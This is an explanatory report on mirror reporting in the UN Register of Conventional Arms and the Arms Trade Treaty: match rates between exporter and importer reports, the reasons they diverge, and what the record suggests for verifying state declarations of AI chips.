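# Comparing exporter and importer reports: arms transfer registers and the declaration of AI chips

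## What mirror reporting is and what it would mean for AI chips

In mirror reporting, the exporter and the importer each report the same transfer, so that anyone can compare the two reports. Governments have used it for conventional weapons since the early 1990s, first through the UN Register of Conventional Arms (the UN Register) and later through the Arms Trade Treaty. Customs offices also unintentionally produce similar paired records, because goods that leave one country's trade statistics should appear in another's. Some researchers now propose that states declare the chips they use for artificial intelligence, which raises the question of whether a seller's report could check a buyer's declaration there too.

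Suppose country A delivers 30 tanks to country B. The following spring, A's government reports exporting 30 tanks to B, and B's government reports importing 30 tanks from A. Neither has proved anything, but each has made a statement that the other could have contradicted, and mirror reporting relies only on that. Comparing the two reports can have five outcomes. The table pairs each outcome with a real case from 1992, the first year of the UN Register. Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf (1993) examined that year's entries transfer by transfer in *Arms Watch*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

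| A reports | B reports | What a reader can tell | A case from 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | The two accounts agree | Italy and New Zealand both reported the same six combat aircraft |
| 30 | 22 | Something moved, but the number is open | The United States reported 492 tanks for Greece; Greece reported 347 |
| 30 | nothing | One government's word | Brazil reported 50,328 rockets for Saudi Arabia, which sent in no report |
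| nothing | 30 | One government's word | Bolivia reported 36 artillery pieces from China, which did not list them |
| nothing | nothing | Nothing | Switzerland sent trainer aircraft to Thailand, and neither reported them |

The analyst decides how far two reports can differ and still count as a match. France reported exporting 26 artillery systems to Singapore, and Singapore reported importing 24. Laurance and colleagues counted this as a match because they allowed a gap of 15 percent. Even with that allowance, only 51 of that year's 192 transfers matched.

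When only one side reports a transfer, the other side's silence can mean different things. Saudi Arabia filed no report that year, so its silence about the rockets carries little information. China did file a report but left out the Bolivian artillery. That omission is more surprising, but it doesn't necessarily indicate concealment. Laurance and colleagues attribute many of the discrepancies to governments defining weapons and dating deliveries differently. They also show that one-sided reports can be useful. They used five suppliers' export reports to reconstruct the import report that Saudi Arabia never filed, listing 483 armored vehicles, 175 artillery pieces and 11 combat aircraft. This is probably the closest thing in the arms record to what people hope to do with chips.

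Mirror reporting can't detect a transfer that neither side reports, because two blank entries look the same as no trade. If both governments file nil reports (statements that they had nothing to declare), their records even agree. A match rate is a share of the transfers that at least one side reported, so a perfect rate is compatible with any amount of hidden trade. The hidden trade also won't be a random sample of all trade, since a deal stays hidden only if both governments leave it out of their reports. The Swiss aircraft are in the table because SIPRI compiles its own list of arms deals from public sources. They are also a borderline case, because the Register's definition of a combat aircraft was loose enough for governments to argue that an armed trainer fell outside it.

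### Where the UN Register came from

Between the world wars, the League of Nations published yearbooks of the arms trade. Attempts to revive the idea at the UN failed for decades; in 1965 the General Assembly voted down a Maltese proposal by 19 votes to 18. The Gulf War made governments more receptive. They discovered how many weapons foreign suppliers had provided to Saddam Hussein before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, according to ATT-BAP's *Annual Report Guidance Booklet* (2024), a manual for officials who report arms transfers. Journalists published lists of the firms involved and what each had sold.

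The five permanent members of the Security Council, who were also the leading arms exporters, first tried to restrain arms transfers. Their talks began in July 1991 and stalled, partly over whether to control orders or deliveries. That left openness, which was the least governments could do. On December 9, 1991, the General Assembly created the Register by 150 votes to none. Cuba and Iraq abstained, and China and Syria did not take part in the vote.

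A register might not have caught the Iraqi build-up that prompted this one. Reporting is voluntary, and Iraq and its suppliers could all have left their entries blank. According to Laurance and colleagues, the founders hoped that a government tempted to omit a transfer would worry that the other state might report it. That works only if the two governments haven't agreed not to report it.

The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Transparency in Armaments* (1991), lists seven categories of weapon. Expert groups have since widened most of them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs gives the newer definitions in its reporting guide, *El comercio de armas notificado en el mundo* (2023).

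| Category | Main threshold in 1991 | Changes by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 16.5 tonnes, 75 mm gun | None |
| Armored combat vehicles | Carries four infantry, or has a 20 mm weapon or an antitank missile launcher | Weapon from 12.5 mm |
| Large-calibre artillery | 100 mm | 75 mm |
| Combat aircraft | Armed, fixed or variable wing | Armed drones added |
| Attack helicopters | Guided weapons with an integrated aiming system | Armed rotary-wing drones added |
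| Warships | 850 tonnes | 500 tonnes, or smaller with long-range missiles or torpedoes |
| Missiles and launchers | Range of 25 km | Portable anti-aircraft missiles added |

Since 2016 the UN has also expected states to report small arms and light weapons, but a government can still report only the seven categories of major conventional arms.

The exporter enters the number of items in each category and the state that finally imports them. The importer enters the number of items in each category and the state that supplied them. Both also enter the state of origin, if it was not the exporter, and any intermediate stop. Optional columns take the model and any comments. The Register has no column for price because its designers cared about military capability, not money. If a government skips the optional columns, it may report only "38 tanks", and a matching report from the other government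 then shows that the numbers agree, though the tanks may not be the same ones.

The exporter and importer are supposed to report the same event, so it matters what counts as a transfer. UNODA advises that both title to the equipment and control over it must pass from one state to another. If state A sells state B tanks that it had already stationed there, the sale counts as a transfer even though nothing crosses a border that year. Sending tanks to its own troops in B does not. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, both governments should report it in the year in which title and control passed. But each government applies its own criteria for when that happens, so they can report the same tanks in different years even if both are honest.

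Nobody at the UN was given the job of comparing the reports. The panel that wrote the procedures in 1992 told the secretariat to file and distribute reports but not to check them, and the founding documents do not contain the word "verification". Thirty years later, UNODA described the pairing of reports as "a built-in verification mechanism", in a passage reproduced in the GunPolicy.org literature library. That description is generous, because the reports are compared only if someone outside the UN chooses to do it.

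The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. The treaty turned the request into an obligation for the states that join it. Under Article 13(3), each party must report its exports and imports for the previous year by May 31. The weapon categories are close to the Register's, with small arms included, and a party may submit the same report for both. Governments may report either authorized or actual transfers, so one side may count licences while the other counts deliveries.

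### From chip design to data center

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. The best-known kind is the data-center GPU (graphics processing unit), which performs a huge number of simple multiplications at once. These multiplications take up most of a model's running time. A tank usually goes from one factory to one army, but an accelerator takes a more complicated route, as in the following invented but ordinary example.

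A company in California designs the chip and sends the design files to a foundry in Taiwan, a company that manufactures chips for others. Only data crosses the border at this stage. The foundry etches the circuits onto silicon wafers. A packaging plant, also in Taiwan, cuts out the chips and joins each one to stacks of fast memory imported from South Korea. The finished accelerator goes to a server maker in Mexico, which mounts it with seven others in a single server. From then on, the accelerator travels as a part of that server. The server crosses into the United States, where a distributor buys it and sells it to a data center in Brazil.

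The accelerator has now crossed three borders, once as a component and twice inside a server, and the officials along the way may each describe it differently. Brazil could truthfully name the United States as the exporter, Mexico as the place of assembly or Taiwan as the place of manufacture. The UN Register has a state of origin column for cases like this, but it has room for only one earlier country. The Register also leaves out Taiwan's transfers, because it covers only those between UN member states and Taiwan isn't one.

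The rule about title and control would cause even more trouble. If an American cloud company ships its own servers to its own building in Brazil, the chips change country but not owner. Read literally, the arms definition would treat this like a government supplying its troops abroad, and neither country would have anything to report. A chip register that copied the definition could miss a large part of the chip movements it was meant to record. To include them, it would have to record location separately from ownership.

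### What a state would declare

Chips attract would-be regulators because they are physical. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) argues that it is easier to place verifiable controls on computing hardware than on the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms. A state declaration is a government's statement of the AI chips or computing sites under its jurisdiction. The most concrete model for one is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty's aim is far more ambitious than record-keeping, but its article on chips would work just as well in a milder agreement.

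The draft covers any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The H100 is a data-center GPU that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each state would locate and inventory all such sets and move them into facilities declared to a central body. The state would then give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international. For international transfers, the sending and receiving states would coordinate with the central body on routing, custody and receipt. No state could destroy chips without oversight.

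Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, the low threshold is useful, because a declaration that listed only the giant sites would leave out many others that matter.

This is a good deal more than the UN Register requests. The Register looks back at deliveries from the previous year and treats national stocks and domestic production as optional background. The draft treaty starts from the stock and wants to hear about movements before they happen. The two kinds of figure have to fit together:

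closing stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − chips scrapped

A country that starts the year with 10,000 accelerators, makes none, exports none, imports 4,000 and scraps 500 should declare 13,500 at the end. Its trading partners' reports can be used to check the import and export figures, but not the opening stock, production or scrapping, which involve no trading partner.

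The choice of counting unit also matters. Arms officials count tanks regardless of model. A treaty that counts in H100-equivalents needs an agreed conversion rate for every chip on the market, and two governments could agree on how many chips changed hands but disagree about how much computing power they provide. If reports listed chip models and quantities alongside the converted total, governments could distinguish these disputes from disputes about missing chips.

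None of this is in force. The draft treaty is a proposal, and Harack and colleagues write about agreements that states "may seek to create".

### Two kinds of mirror

If such a regime came about, a state's declaration could be compared with two kinds of report. A state-to-state mirror, which follows the arms model, compares state A's declared chip exports to state B with B's declared imports from A. A company-to-state mirror compares B's declaration with a supplier's record of its sales, shipments or services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes one component for this, a registry in which the key firms in the chip supply chain would have to list their production facilities with a central verifier.

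In the earlier example, a country declared 4,000 imported accelerators. If A's government reports that its exporters shipped 6,000 there, the two states have a difference of 2,000 chips to explain. If A's government also reports 4,000, or reports nothing, comparing the two states' reports won't reveal any undeclared chips. A server maker's records might still show the 6,000. Firms keep such records to send invoices and honor warranties, and would do so whether or not a treaty existed.

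Company reports and state declarations can differ by thousands of units even when nobody is hiding anything. A firm that sells to a distributor may know the distributor's address but not the data center's. Firms also record sales by financial year and customer billing address, while a state would declare the chips physically on its territory.

The company-to-state mirror adds a source other than the two governments. In the arms registers, a transfer goes unrecorded if both governments leave it out. With chips, a foundry, a designer, a server maker and a distributor may each have handled the same hardware, often in different countries, and any of their records could reveal the transfer. That depends on the firms being free to report against the wishes of the governments concerned, since a chipmaker that answers to the state whose declaration is being checked provides little independent confirmation.

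## How often exporters and importers agree in the UN Register

Across all the studies that have compared exporters' and importers' reports to the UN Register, the two sides agreed on 10 to 42 percent of transfers between governments that both took part. Much of this variation arises because analysts counted different things and allowed different gaps between the two sides' numbers.

### The comparisons, from 1992 to 2017

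Laurance and colleagues counted 192 transfers for 1992, taking 159 from export forms and adding 33 that appeared only on import forms. In 51 of these, one of the two governments had sent the UN nothing, so the reports could not match. Both governments took part in the Register for the other 141 transfers. They agreed on 51 of those (the same number as above by coincidence), or 36 percent. They gave different numbers for another 17, and in 73 cases one government listed a transfer that the other left out.

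Counting weapons instead of transfers gives quite different results, mainly because of Brazil's huge delivery of rockets to Saudi Arabia. Both sides confirmed 12 percent of all weapons, or 39 percent if the rockets are excluded. If Saudi Arabia had filed a single form listing the rockets, the 12 percent would have been about 80 percent.

The share of tanks verified depends on what an analyst means by "verified". The book's summary says that cross-checking could verify 90 percent of the 1,733 tanks, and exporters and importers did both report deals covering that share. But they gave different numbers for deals covering 1,241 of the tanks, and their numbers matched only for deals covering 329, or 19 percent.

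Agreement was no better a few years later. In *Developing the UN Register*, Chalmers and Greene (1997) examined the returns that governments filed in 1997, which cover transfers made in 1996. They checked only the transfers that exporters listed. Of these 152 transfers, 96 went to states that had also filed a return, and 40 of those 96 (42 percent) matched the importer's report. The rate for American exports was only 18 percent. The United States was also the only Western country that did not name the types of weapon it had exported, so readers had little information for resolving differences between its figures and an importer's.

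The match rate for reported exports barely changed in the next year's returns. Chalmers and Greene (1999), in *The UN Register of Conventional Arms*, put it at about 40 percent overall and 24 percent for the United States. Most returns still differed, although the United States had by then begun to name weapon types, which made it easier to find out why.

SIPRI (2015), an analysis by Pieter and Siemon Wezeman, found much less agreement. It covered 50 cases in which both the exporter and the importer had filed returns. The numbers agreed exactly in 5 of them. In 6 cases both governments listed the transfer but gave different numbers, and in the other 39 only one of them listed it. The Wezemans were working in September, less than four months after the reporting deadline, when Russia, China, France, Italy and Israel did not appear to have reported yet. They also allowed no margin of error,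 but even a generous margin would have produced at most 11 matches, or 22 percent.

The most detailed recent comparison is Wezeman's *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (2019), which counts lines, meaning single entries on a country's form. Exporters filed 306 lines for 2017. After Wezeman excluded irrelevant entries and those for countries that had filed nothing, 81 lines remained, of which 20 (25 percent) matched an import line. Importers filed 83 lines, of which 53 could be checked the same way, and 20 of those (38 percent) matched an export line. These are presumably the same 20 deals reported by both sides, and the import rate is higher only because importers listed fewer deals.

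Wezeman was fairly lenient about what counted as a match. The two numbers could differ by up to 25 percent, so 100 vehicles on one form and 80 on the other would match. Lines without a description of the weapon could also match if the numbers were roughly the same.

Counting by unit changes the result again, because a single order can include more missiles than the number of tanks traded in a year. The table gives the exporters' figures for 2017.

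| Category | Units that exporters reported | Units in matched lines |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 191 | 20 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 2,816 | 70 |
| Large-calibre artillery | 1,242 | 28 |
| Combat aircraft | 179 | 23 |
| Attack helicopters | 154 | 0 |
| Warships | 19 | 0 |
| Missiles and launchers | 19,923 | 5,920 |
| Total | 24,524 | 6,061 |

Missiles and launchers make up 5,920 of the 6,061 matched units in exporters' reports. Exporters' match rate by unit is 25 percent, but it falls to 3 percent (141 of 4,601) if missiles and launchers are excluded. The importers' rate is 64 percent (6,160 of 9,663), and the matched units are again nearly all missiles. All of these totals include weapons traded with countries that filed nothing, so the rates by unit are not directly comparable with the rates by line. The same year's returns can therefore yield a match rate of 3 percent or 64 percent.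 Chip shipments vary in size at least as much, from a few servers to tens of thousands of accelerators, and a chip register that published only one kind of rate could be just as misleading.

Even the matched lines don't add up to the same totals. Exporters reported 70 armored vehicles in these lines and importers reported 113, a larger gap than the 25 percent allowance. Wezeman doesn't explain the difference.

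### Why the rates don't form a trend

| Year of transfers | What the analyst counted | Matches | Gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | All reported transfers | 51 of 192 (27%) | 15% |
| 1992 | Transfers between states that both filed | 51 of 141 (36%) | 15% |
| 1996 | Export entries to states that filed | 40 of 96 (42%) | None given |
| 2014, early returns | Transfers between states that both filed | 5 of 50 (10%) | None |
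| 2017 | Export lines to states that filed | 20 of 81 (25%) | 25% |
| 2017 | Import lines from states that filed | 20 of 53 (38%) | 25% |

Almost every row of the table has its own denominator and tolerance, so the rise, sharp fall and partial recovery in the figures from top to bottom do not show a trend in agreement.

Some governments report equipment that the Register doesn't cover, such as museum pieces. Laurance and colleagues counted these entries, but Wezeman excluded them. By Wezeman's figures, including them would have raised the number of export lines to check from 81 to roughly 150.

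The match rate also depends on when it is calculated, because governments keep filing after the deadline. The UN's report on 2017 included returns from 36 states. By March 2019 Wezeman could find 48, including four in a database that the UN had discontinued. A match rate calculated from the UN's report would have been different if recalculated the following spring, although no government had changed its figures.

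It is more informative to compare only the exporters' entries for states that also filed. On that basis, the match rate was 42 percent for 1996 and 25 percent for 2017. For 1992 it must lie between 36 and 47 percent, depending on how many of the 33 import-only transfers came from exporters that had filed. Wezeman's allowance for 2017 was wider than the one for 1992, and he had removed the irrelevant entries, which importers would often have no reason to report. Both choices should have raised the 2017 rate, yet it is the lowest of the three. There is no sign that agreement improved over the 25 years, and it probably got worse, although with only 81 lines, one large exporter's habits can shift the rate by several points.

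### Where the mismatches come from

Many of the mismatches that analysts have traced arose because the two governments used slightly different criteria for what to report. For 1992, Malta reported importing three patrol boats from Italy and four from Germany. Boats that small would have needed missiles to qualify as warships, and Laurance and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that these had any. An importer that over-reports like this will disagree with an exporter that applies the definition correctly.

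The same year, Germany listed five deliveries of artillery rockets to Britain, France and Italy, 6,462 rockets in all, but none of the recipients listed them. The recipients may not have thought of the rockets as imports because the launcher that fires them was a joint product. Weapons that arrive as kits cause similar mismatches, since the importer may report them as its own production.

When an exporter and importer assign a transfer to different years, it can appear in the Register as two unmatched transfers. Germany reported a submarine exported to South Korea for 1992 because the two sides had signed the necessary documents that year. In early 1993 the submarine was still on sea trials in the Baltic and the North Sea under the German flag. South Korea left it out of its 1992 return and could be expected to report it for 1993, when Germany would not.

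More recent American returns contain several similar puzzles. According to SIPRI, the United States reported delivering 20 F-16 fighters to Egypt in 2013, but only eight had gone when it suspended most military aid, and the last 12 did not arrive until mid-2015. For 2014 it reported five patrol aircraft for Pakistan that were probably still in the United States for upgrades. Britain reported some fighters as an annual average based on export licences.

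Governments disagree more predictably about leases and loans. The United States does not report weapons it leases or lends, because it still owns them, whereas the country that receives them often does. Greece's return for 1992 included seven frigates on lease from the United States, and Laurance and colleagues mention them among the definitional problems behind that year's many unmatched ships. This kind of mismatch would recur however careful both governments were. A rule stating whether a lease counts as a transfer would remove it.

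Exporters also report equipment that is not meant for military use. Britain's return for 2014 had 35 entries for exports of major arms, and only two were for military users. Most of the others were old ships going for scrap, or aircraft and armored vehicles from the 1940s and 1950s going to museums and collectors. An official compiling the importing country's return may never hear that a private collector has bought an old tank. Wezeman found that about a quarter of all lines in exporters' and importers' returns for 2017 concerned equipment outside the Register's scope or gave the wrong number of units. Britain usually notes non-military use in its remarks, as a UN expert group recommended in 2006, so an analyst can discard those entries. Several central European countries were less clear about vehicles that had crossed the border only for overhaul or destruction.

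Some mistakes are clerical. South Africa at first reported exporting two Impala combat aircraft to Cameroon in 1997, while Cameroon reported importing six. South Africa checked its records, found its error and sent the UN a correction. Japan entered its 2017 imports as exports. Ireland listed six machine guns, imported for testing, in the battle tank category. Turkmenistan reported sending Russia 530 tanks and 134 combat aircraft in 1996, none of which Russia reported receiving. Chalmers and Greene suspected that Turkmenistan had sent in an inventory of its own forces.

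Only the South African case shows the full process by which comparing exporter and importer reports can improve the record. The two countries' numbers differed, the difference prompted someone to investigate, and the published record improved. This required only that both countries file reports with numbers and that one of them care enough to check.

Secrecy accounts for another group of mismatches. Governments are most reluctant to give figures for missiles. Wezeman attributes this to the fact that missiles are ammunition, and ammunition stocks often reveal more about how a country could fight than the number of its tanks or ships does. In its 2017 return, China entered "Not declared" for the number of missiles or launchers it had sent to Pakistan, and Sweden entered "Classified" for one export and one import. Australia did not declare how many it had imported from the United States, but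 the American return listed four. Mirror reporting exposed the number Australia had withheld, but this was a small secret between allies, and it came out only because the United States was willing to report it.

Exporters and importers may sometimes agree to keep a transfer quiet. Wezeman lists this among the possible reasons for missing transfers, alongside mistakes and miscommunication. He doesn't show that any particular pair of governments made such an agreement, although Russia and Belarus both left out at least four tanks whose delivery had been publicly announced in 2017.

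Analysts have generally considered most mismatches between exporters' and importers' reports innocent. Laurance and colleagues found no evidence of cheating in the first year's returns, and Chalmers and Greene wrote that discrepancies rarely seemed to reflect an intention to mislead. This view is convincing because so many mismatches have ordinary explanations. But a deal that both governments left out doesn't produce a mismatch, so we can learn little from mismatches about how often governments agree to hide a deal.

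Some discrepancies over large transfers also remain unexplained. Hungary reported importing 100 T-72 tanks from Belarus in 1996, but Belarus did not report exporting any to Hungary that year or earlier. A hundred tanks are hard to overlook, and they are unlikely to have been leased or imported as museum pieces.

### When agreement is a warning sign

Chalmers and Greene argued in both of their reports that some level of discrepancy was probably healthy, because two governments whose figures always match may have agreed on them beforehand.

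Iran was Chalmers and Greene's most striking case. In each of the Register's first five years, Iran's return exactly matched what its suppliers had already submitted. By comparison, fewer than a quarter of American exports matched the importers' returns in the two years they examined. China, a prominent supplier to Iran, stopped reporting in 1998. Iran had still not filed its own return by the following March, though it had often filed late before.

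Iran could have matched its suppliers' reports without anyone's cooperation. It often filed late, so an official in Tehran could have copied the numbers the suppliers had already submitted. With either copying or collusion, the importer's report would have agreed with the exporter's no matter what had been delivered, so it adds no evidence.

A match is more trustworthy when there are signs that the two governments worked separately. There were many such signs for 1992. The Netherlands and Greece reported the same 171 mortars, but the Dutch added a brief reference to the redistribution of weapons under a European arms treaty, while the Greeks wrote a 25-word comment. Laurance and colleagues saw very little evidence, even among the matches, that trading partners had coordinated their returns.

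In 1997, however, a UN group of government experts reviewing the Register encouraged states to consult each other to prevent or resolve discrepancies. Resolving a discrepancy after both returns are public does little harm. In the Impala case, anyone could see both original numbers and the correction. Preventing a discrepancy by comparing numbers before filing is riskier, because the public then sees only the agreed version and cannot tell whether the two governments were careful or dishonest.

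Governments could avoid many mismatches without showing each other any figures by agreeing in advance on whether a lease counts as a transfer, which document sets the transfer date, and how to record a weapon that arrives in pieces. Governments reporting to a chip register could likewise agree on definitions first, then file separately, and compare reports only after both have been submitted.

### How many states take part

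The match rates above mostly leave out transfers for which one government filed no return, and there are now many of these. In the 1990s the UN received between 85 and 99 returns a year. The number peaked at 124 for 2001, stayed above 100 until 2006, and then fell to 48 for 2017, a quarter of the UN's members.

Importers were much less likely than exporters to keep reporting. Nine of the ten largest exporters of major arms in 2013–17 filed a return for 2017, but only three of the ten largest importers did. As a result, half of the exporters' lines (153 of 306) concerned deliveries to countries that had not filed, whereas only 11 of the importers' 83 lines concerned deliveries from such countries.

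This is why the Register can look comprehensive and still be hard to check. UNODA estimates that it captures around 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade. Wezeman considers that plausible because the big exporters report in most years, but he estimates that importers report substantially less than half of the trade. Most entries in the Register rest on a single government's report. The 20 matches for 2017 amount to less than 7 percent of the lines exporters filed.

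The gap also varies by region, and the Register has always received few returns from the Middle East. Members of the Arab League did not take part in the 1990s, objecting that it did not cover nuclear weapons. For 1996 alone, exporters reported transfers of 484 tanks and 1,463 armored combat vehicles to the Middle East and North Africa, where only Israel and Iran reported regularly. Qatar's submission for 2013 contained no figures, only a statement that the country was not seeking to stockpile surplus weapons. At the time, Qatar was announcing its largest arms purchases yet.

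In sub-Saharan Africa, no country except South Africa reported a transfer until Cameroon declared its six Impalas in 1998. The other countries that took part filed nil reports and had nothing to declare. Exporters listed deliveries to Botswana, Eritrea, Rwanda and several other countries in the region, but those countries had not filed reports.

Counting participants can therefore be misleading. Kiribati, Micronesia, Niue, San Marino and Venezuela joined the Register for the first time in 1998. Participation reached a new high, but all five reported no imports and no exports. The number of governments that have ever reported is even less useful, since it can only go up. It was 149 when the United Nations (2000) published an expert review of the Register. UNODA now puts it at 175 member states, although far fewer report each year than did then.

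A nil report can be more useful than no report if another country's return contradicts it. Exporters named 86 countries as recipients for 2017. Only 33 of these filed a return, and 15 of those reported no imports. Some of these contradictions probably involve museum pieces or vehicles sent away for repair, but each gives an analyst a specific question to ask the two governments.

The fall in participation seems to have had more to do with paperwork than with a growing wish for secrecy. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar (2020), in *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls*, looked at three instruments: the Register, the Arms Trade Treaty and an exchange run by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Reporting to each had declined, but the number of states that reported to at least one stayed at 74 or 75 a year from 2016 to 2018. Many governments had the figures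 ready and sent them to one office but not another. For 2017, 18 states reported to the treaty's secretariat but not to the Register.

The treaty's members have since tried to fix this with a checkbox on the treaty's reporting form. A government can tick it to pass its report on to the UN as the basis for a Register return. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) presents the option as a response to "reporting fatigue". According to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by a policy officer at the treaty's secretariat, governments sent 41 of the 70 treaty reports for 2025 to the UN this way, up from 31 of 80 for 2021.

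Register participation has partly recovered over the same period. Nijs counted 68 returns for 2025 as of late August 2026, plus apparently four more available only on UNODA's website. On the same basis, there were 76 for 2024 and 72 for 2023. These totals are about 50% higher than the total for 2017 but still well below the peak.

The checkbox can do little to get returns from the importers whose returns are most needed, because it applies only to states that have joined the treaty. In 2019, Wezeman counted 59 UN members that had neither signed nor joined it, including several major exporters and most of the importers in the Middle East and Asia.

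## Treaty reports: licences, deliveries and withheld figures

Article 13(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty requires annual reports, but its rules are loose enough that two governments can both follow them, describe the same deal honestly, and still file reports that cannot be compared.

A government may report authorized exports (licences) or actual exports (deliveries or changes of ownership), and it may leave out information that it considers commercially sensitive or relevant to national security. The article entitles only the other parties to see the reports, so a government may also keep its report from the public. The parties' reporting template also lets governments give either the number of weapons or their value. Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, explain that the parties added the option of giving value so that governments could protect sensitive information without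 leaving a transfer out altogether.

### One licence, three years of deliveries

Suppose that in 2024 state A licenses a company to export 100 armored vehicles to state B. The company delivers 30 that year, 50 in 2025 and 20 in 2026, and B reports each batch as it arrives. The table shows what A might report, depending on the method it uses.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
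| A reports authorized exports | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A reports actual exports | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| A spreads the licence evenly over three years | 33 | 33 | 34 | 100 |
| B reports actual imports | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

If A reports deliveries, the two governments' figures match every year. If A reports the licence instead, B seems to have left out 70 vehicles in 2024, and A seems to have left out 50 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. If A spreads the licence evenly over the three years, an analyst who allows a gap of 25 percent will find a match only in 2024.

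The totals agree in every row, so an analyst could compare running totals instead of single years, but only if the company delivers everything on the licence. Germany warns in its report on 2024 that its licences set maximum quantities, can run for more than a year and may be extended. If B cancels the last 20 vehicles, A's authorized total stays at 100 and B's imports stop at 80. The reports would look the same if the company had delivered all 100 and B had concealed 20.

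A licence figure is therefore a ceiling, which makes it much more useful for catching an importer that declares too much than one that declares too little. If B reported 120 vehicles, either one of the reports would be wrong or the company would have shipped more than A allowed. But if B reports 80, the company may simply have shipped fewer than A allowed. Declaring too little is the more important error for anyone worried about hidden weapons or chips.

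Reported values are even harder to compare with item counts. If A reports exports worth €400 million and B reports 100 vehicles, an analyst needs the contract price to match the two reports, and that price may also cover spare parts and training.

### What governments reported for 2024

Stohl and Bramlett read the 50 public reports on 2024 transfers that governments had filed by October 5, 2025. Of these, 35 listed exports of small arms and light weapons, and 22 listed exports of major weapons.

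| Basis of the export figures | Major weapons | Small arms and light weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 12 | 17 |
| Authorized | 4 | 10 |
| A mixture | 3 | 6 |
| Not stated | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 35 |

Mixing authorized and actual transfers in a report need not be a problem if the report distinguishes them. Belgium marked each of its major-weapon entries as authorized or actual, and Denmark gave separate authorized and actual quantities for its armored vehicles. Britain noted that its data reflected both kinds of transfer but did not say which figures were which, so the note hardly helps a reader match a British entry with an importer's.

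A single government may use different methods for different weapons. Germany, for example, reported deliveries for major weapons but licences for small arms. A reader who assumed that the whole report counted deliveries would misread the small arms figures.

Governments have not moved toward a common method since reporting began. Bales and Mutschler (2016), in *After the First Annual Reports to the Arms Trade Treaty*, found that 21 of the 30 governments publicly reporting major-weapon transfers for 2015 gave actual figures. They urged the treaty's parties to standardize the reporting template and make it mandatory. The parties adopted a new template in 2021, and 40 of the 50 public reporters used it for 2024, but it still lets each government choose whether to report actual figures.

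Some entries cannot be matched with a trading partner's report. Iceland gave only the number of items it exported, not their destinations, as in all its earlier reports. Norway entered "multiple states" as the destination for several of its exports of major weapons. The Czech Republic left out imports from other EU members, saying that those members' export tables already contained the information. This saves work but removes the second account that mirror reporting depends on. If Germany's report omitted a shipment to Prague, for example, the omission could not be detected from the Czech report.

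### Eight Typhoons or eleven

Readers of the UN Register can mistake a licence figure for a delivery figure. Britain reported eight Typhoon combat aircraft for 2014, while the manufacturer, BAE Systems, reported delivering 11 to Saudi Arabia that year. According to SIPRI, the British government explained elsewhere that it reports an annual average based on export licences that are valid for several years.

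This case matches the third row of the invented example, and it need not involve any deceit. The average might catch up with the deliveries over the life of the licences, but readers of the Register see only "8", with no sign that it is an average. An honest Saudi return would have contradicted the British figure by listing 11 aircraft, but Saudi Arabia had never filed a return, so the contradiction came from the manufacturer. This is a small example of what supplier-side reports (records kept by the company that supplied the goods) might add to state declarations.

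Averaging does not explain everything missing from the British returns. BAE also openly reported continuing deliveries of Storm Shadow cruise missiles to Saudi Arabia in 2013. SIPRI found no mention of such deliveries in any British return, although the missiles clearly fall within the Register's definitions.

The same uncertainty appeared in the first treaty reports. Britain reported exporting two combat aircraft, 15 attack helicopters and ten missile launchers to Italy in 2015, but did not say whether its figures were for licences or deliveries. Italy, which reported actual imports, listed combat aircraft and missiles from the United States and nothing from Britain. Bales and Mutschler concluded that the reports alone could not show whether the weapons had not yet arrived or Italy had left them out.

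### How often treaty reports match

Control Arms' *Statement at the Working Group on Transparency and Reporting* (2018) gives the only overall match rate for treaty reports cited here. Control Arms, a coalition of campaign groups, examined small-arms data from 17 countries for its *ATT Monitor* and found that only 6 percent of 435 export entries, or about 26, exactly matched the importer's entry.

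That is a low rate even by the standards of the UN Register, but the test allowed no margin of error, and small arms are probably harder to match than tanks. Dealers sell them in many small consignments, and the reports for 2024 suggest that governments are more likely to use licence figures for them. Control Arms suggested that the rate was also low because some governments were unsure what to report, some lacked staff, and some were reluctant to give details.

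Individual contradictions are more informative than the rate. For 2015, Bosnia and Herzegovina filed nil reports for exports and imports, but Serbia reported importing 540 large-calibre artillery systems from Bosnia. Ireland filed a nil report for imports, but Sweden reported sending it missile launchers. Albania reported exporting 156 mortars to the Czech Republic, which did not list them. The later Czech practice of omitting EU suppliers would not explain that omission, because Albania is not in the EU.

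Differences in timing may explain some of these cases, but 540 artillery systems would be hard to overlook. Bales and Mutschler argued that the contradictions show why comparing reports is worthwhile, since without the Serbian report nobody would have had reason to question the Bosnian one. They also noted that no government criticized current reporting practices at the parties' conference that August. Even the governments with the most standing to ask about the contradictions did not do so there.

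### Who reports, and who can read the reports

By late August 2026, the treaty's parties had submitted 70 of the 115 reports due for 2025, or 61 percent, according to Nijs. Only 41 percent had arrived on time. Late reports will raise the final rate. Between March and August 2026, the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles submitted a total of 11 overdue reports, some for transfers as far back as 2017.

| Year of transfers | Reports due | Submitted by August 2026 | Share |
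|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 53 | 87% |
| 2018 | 92 | 72 | 78% |
| 2021 | 110 | 80 | 73% |
| 2024 | 113 | 78 | 69% |
| 2025 | 115 | 70 | 61% |

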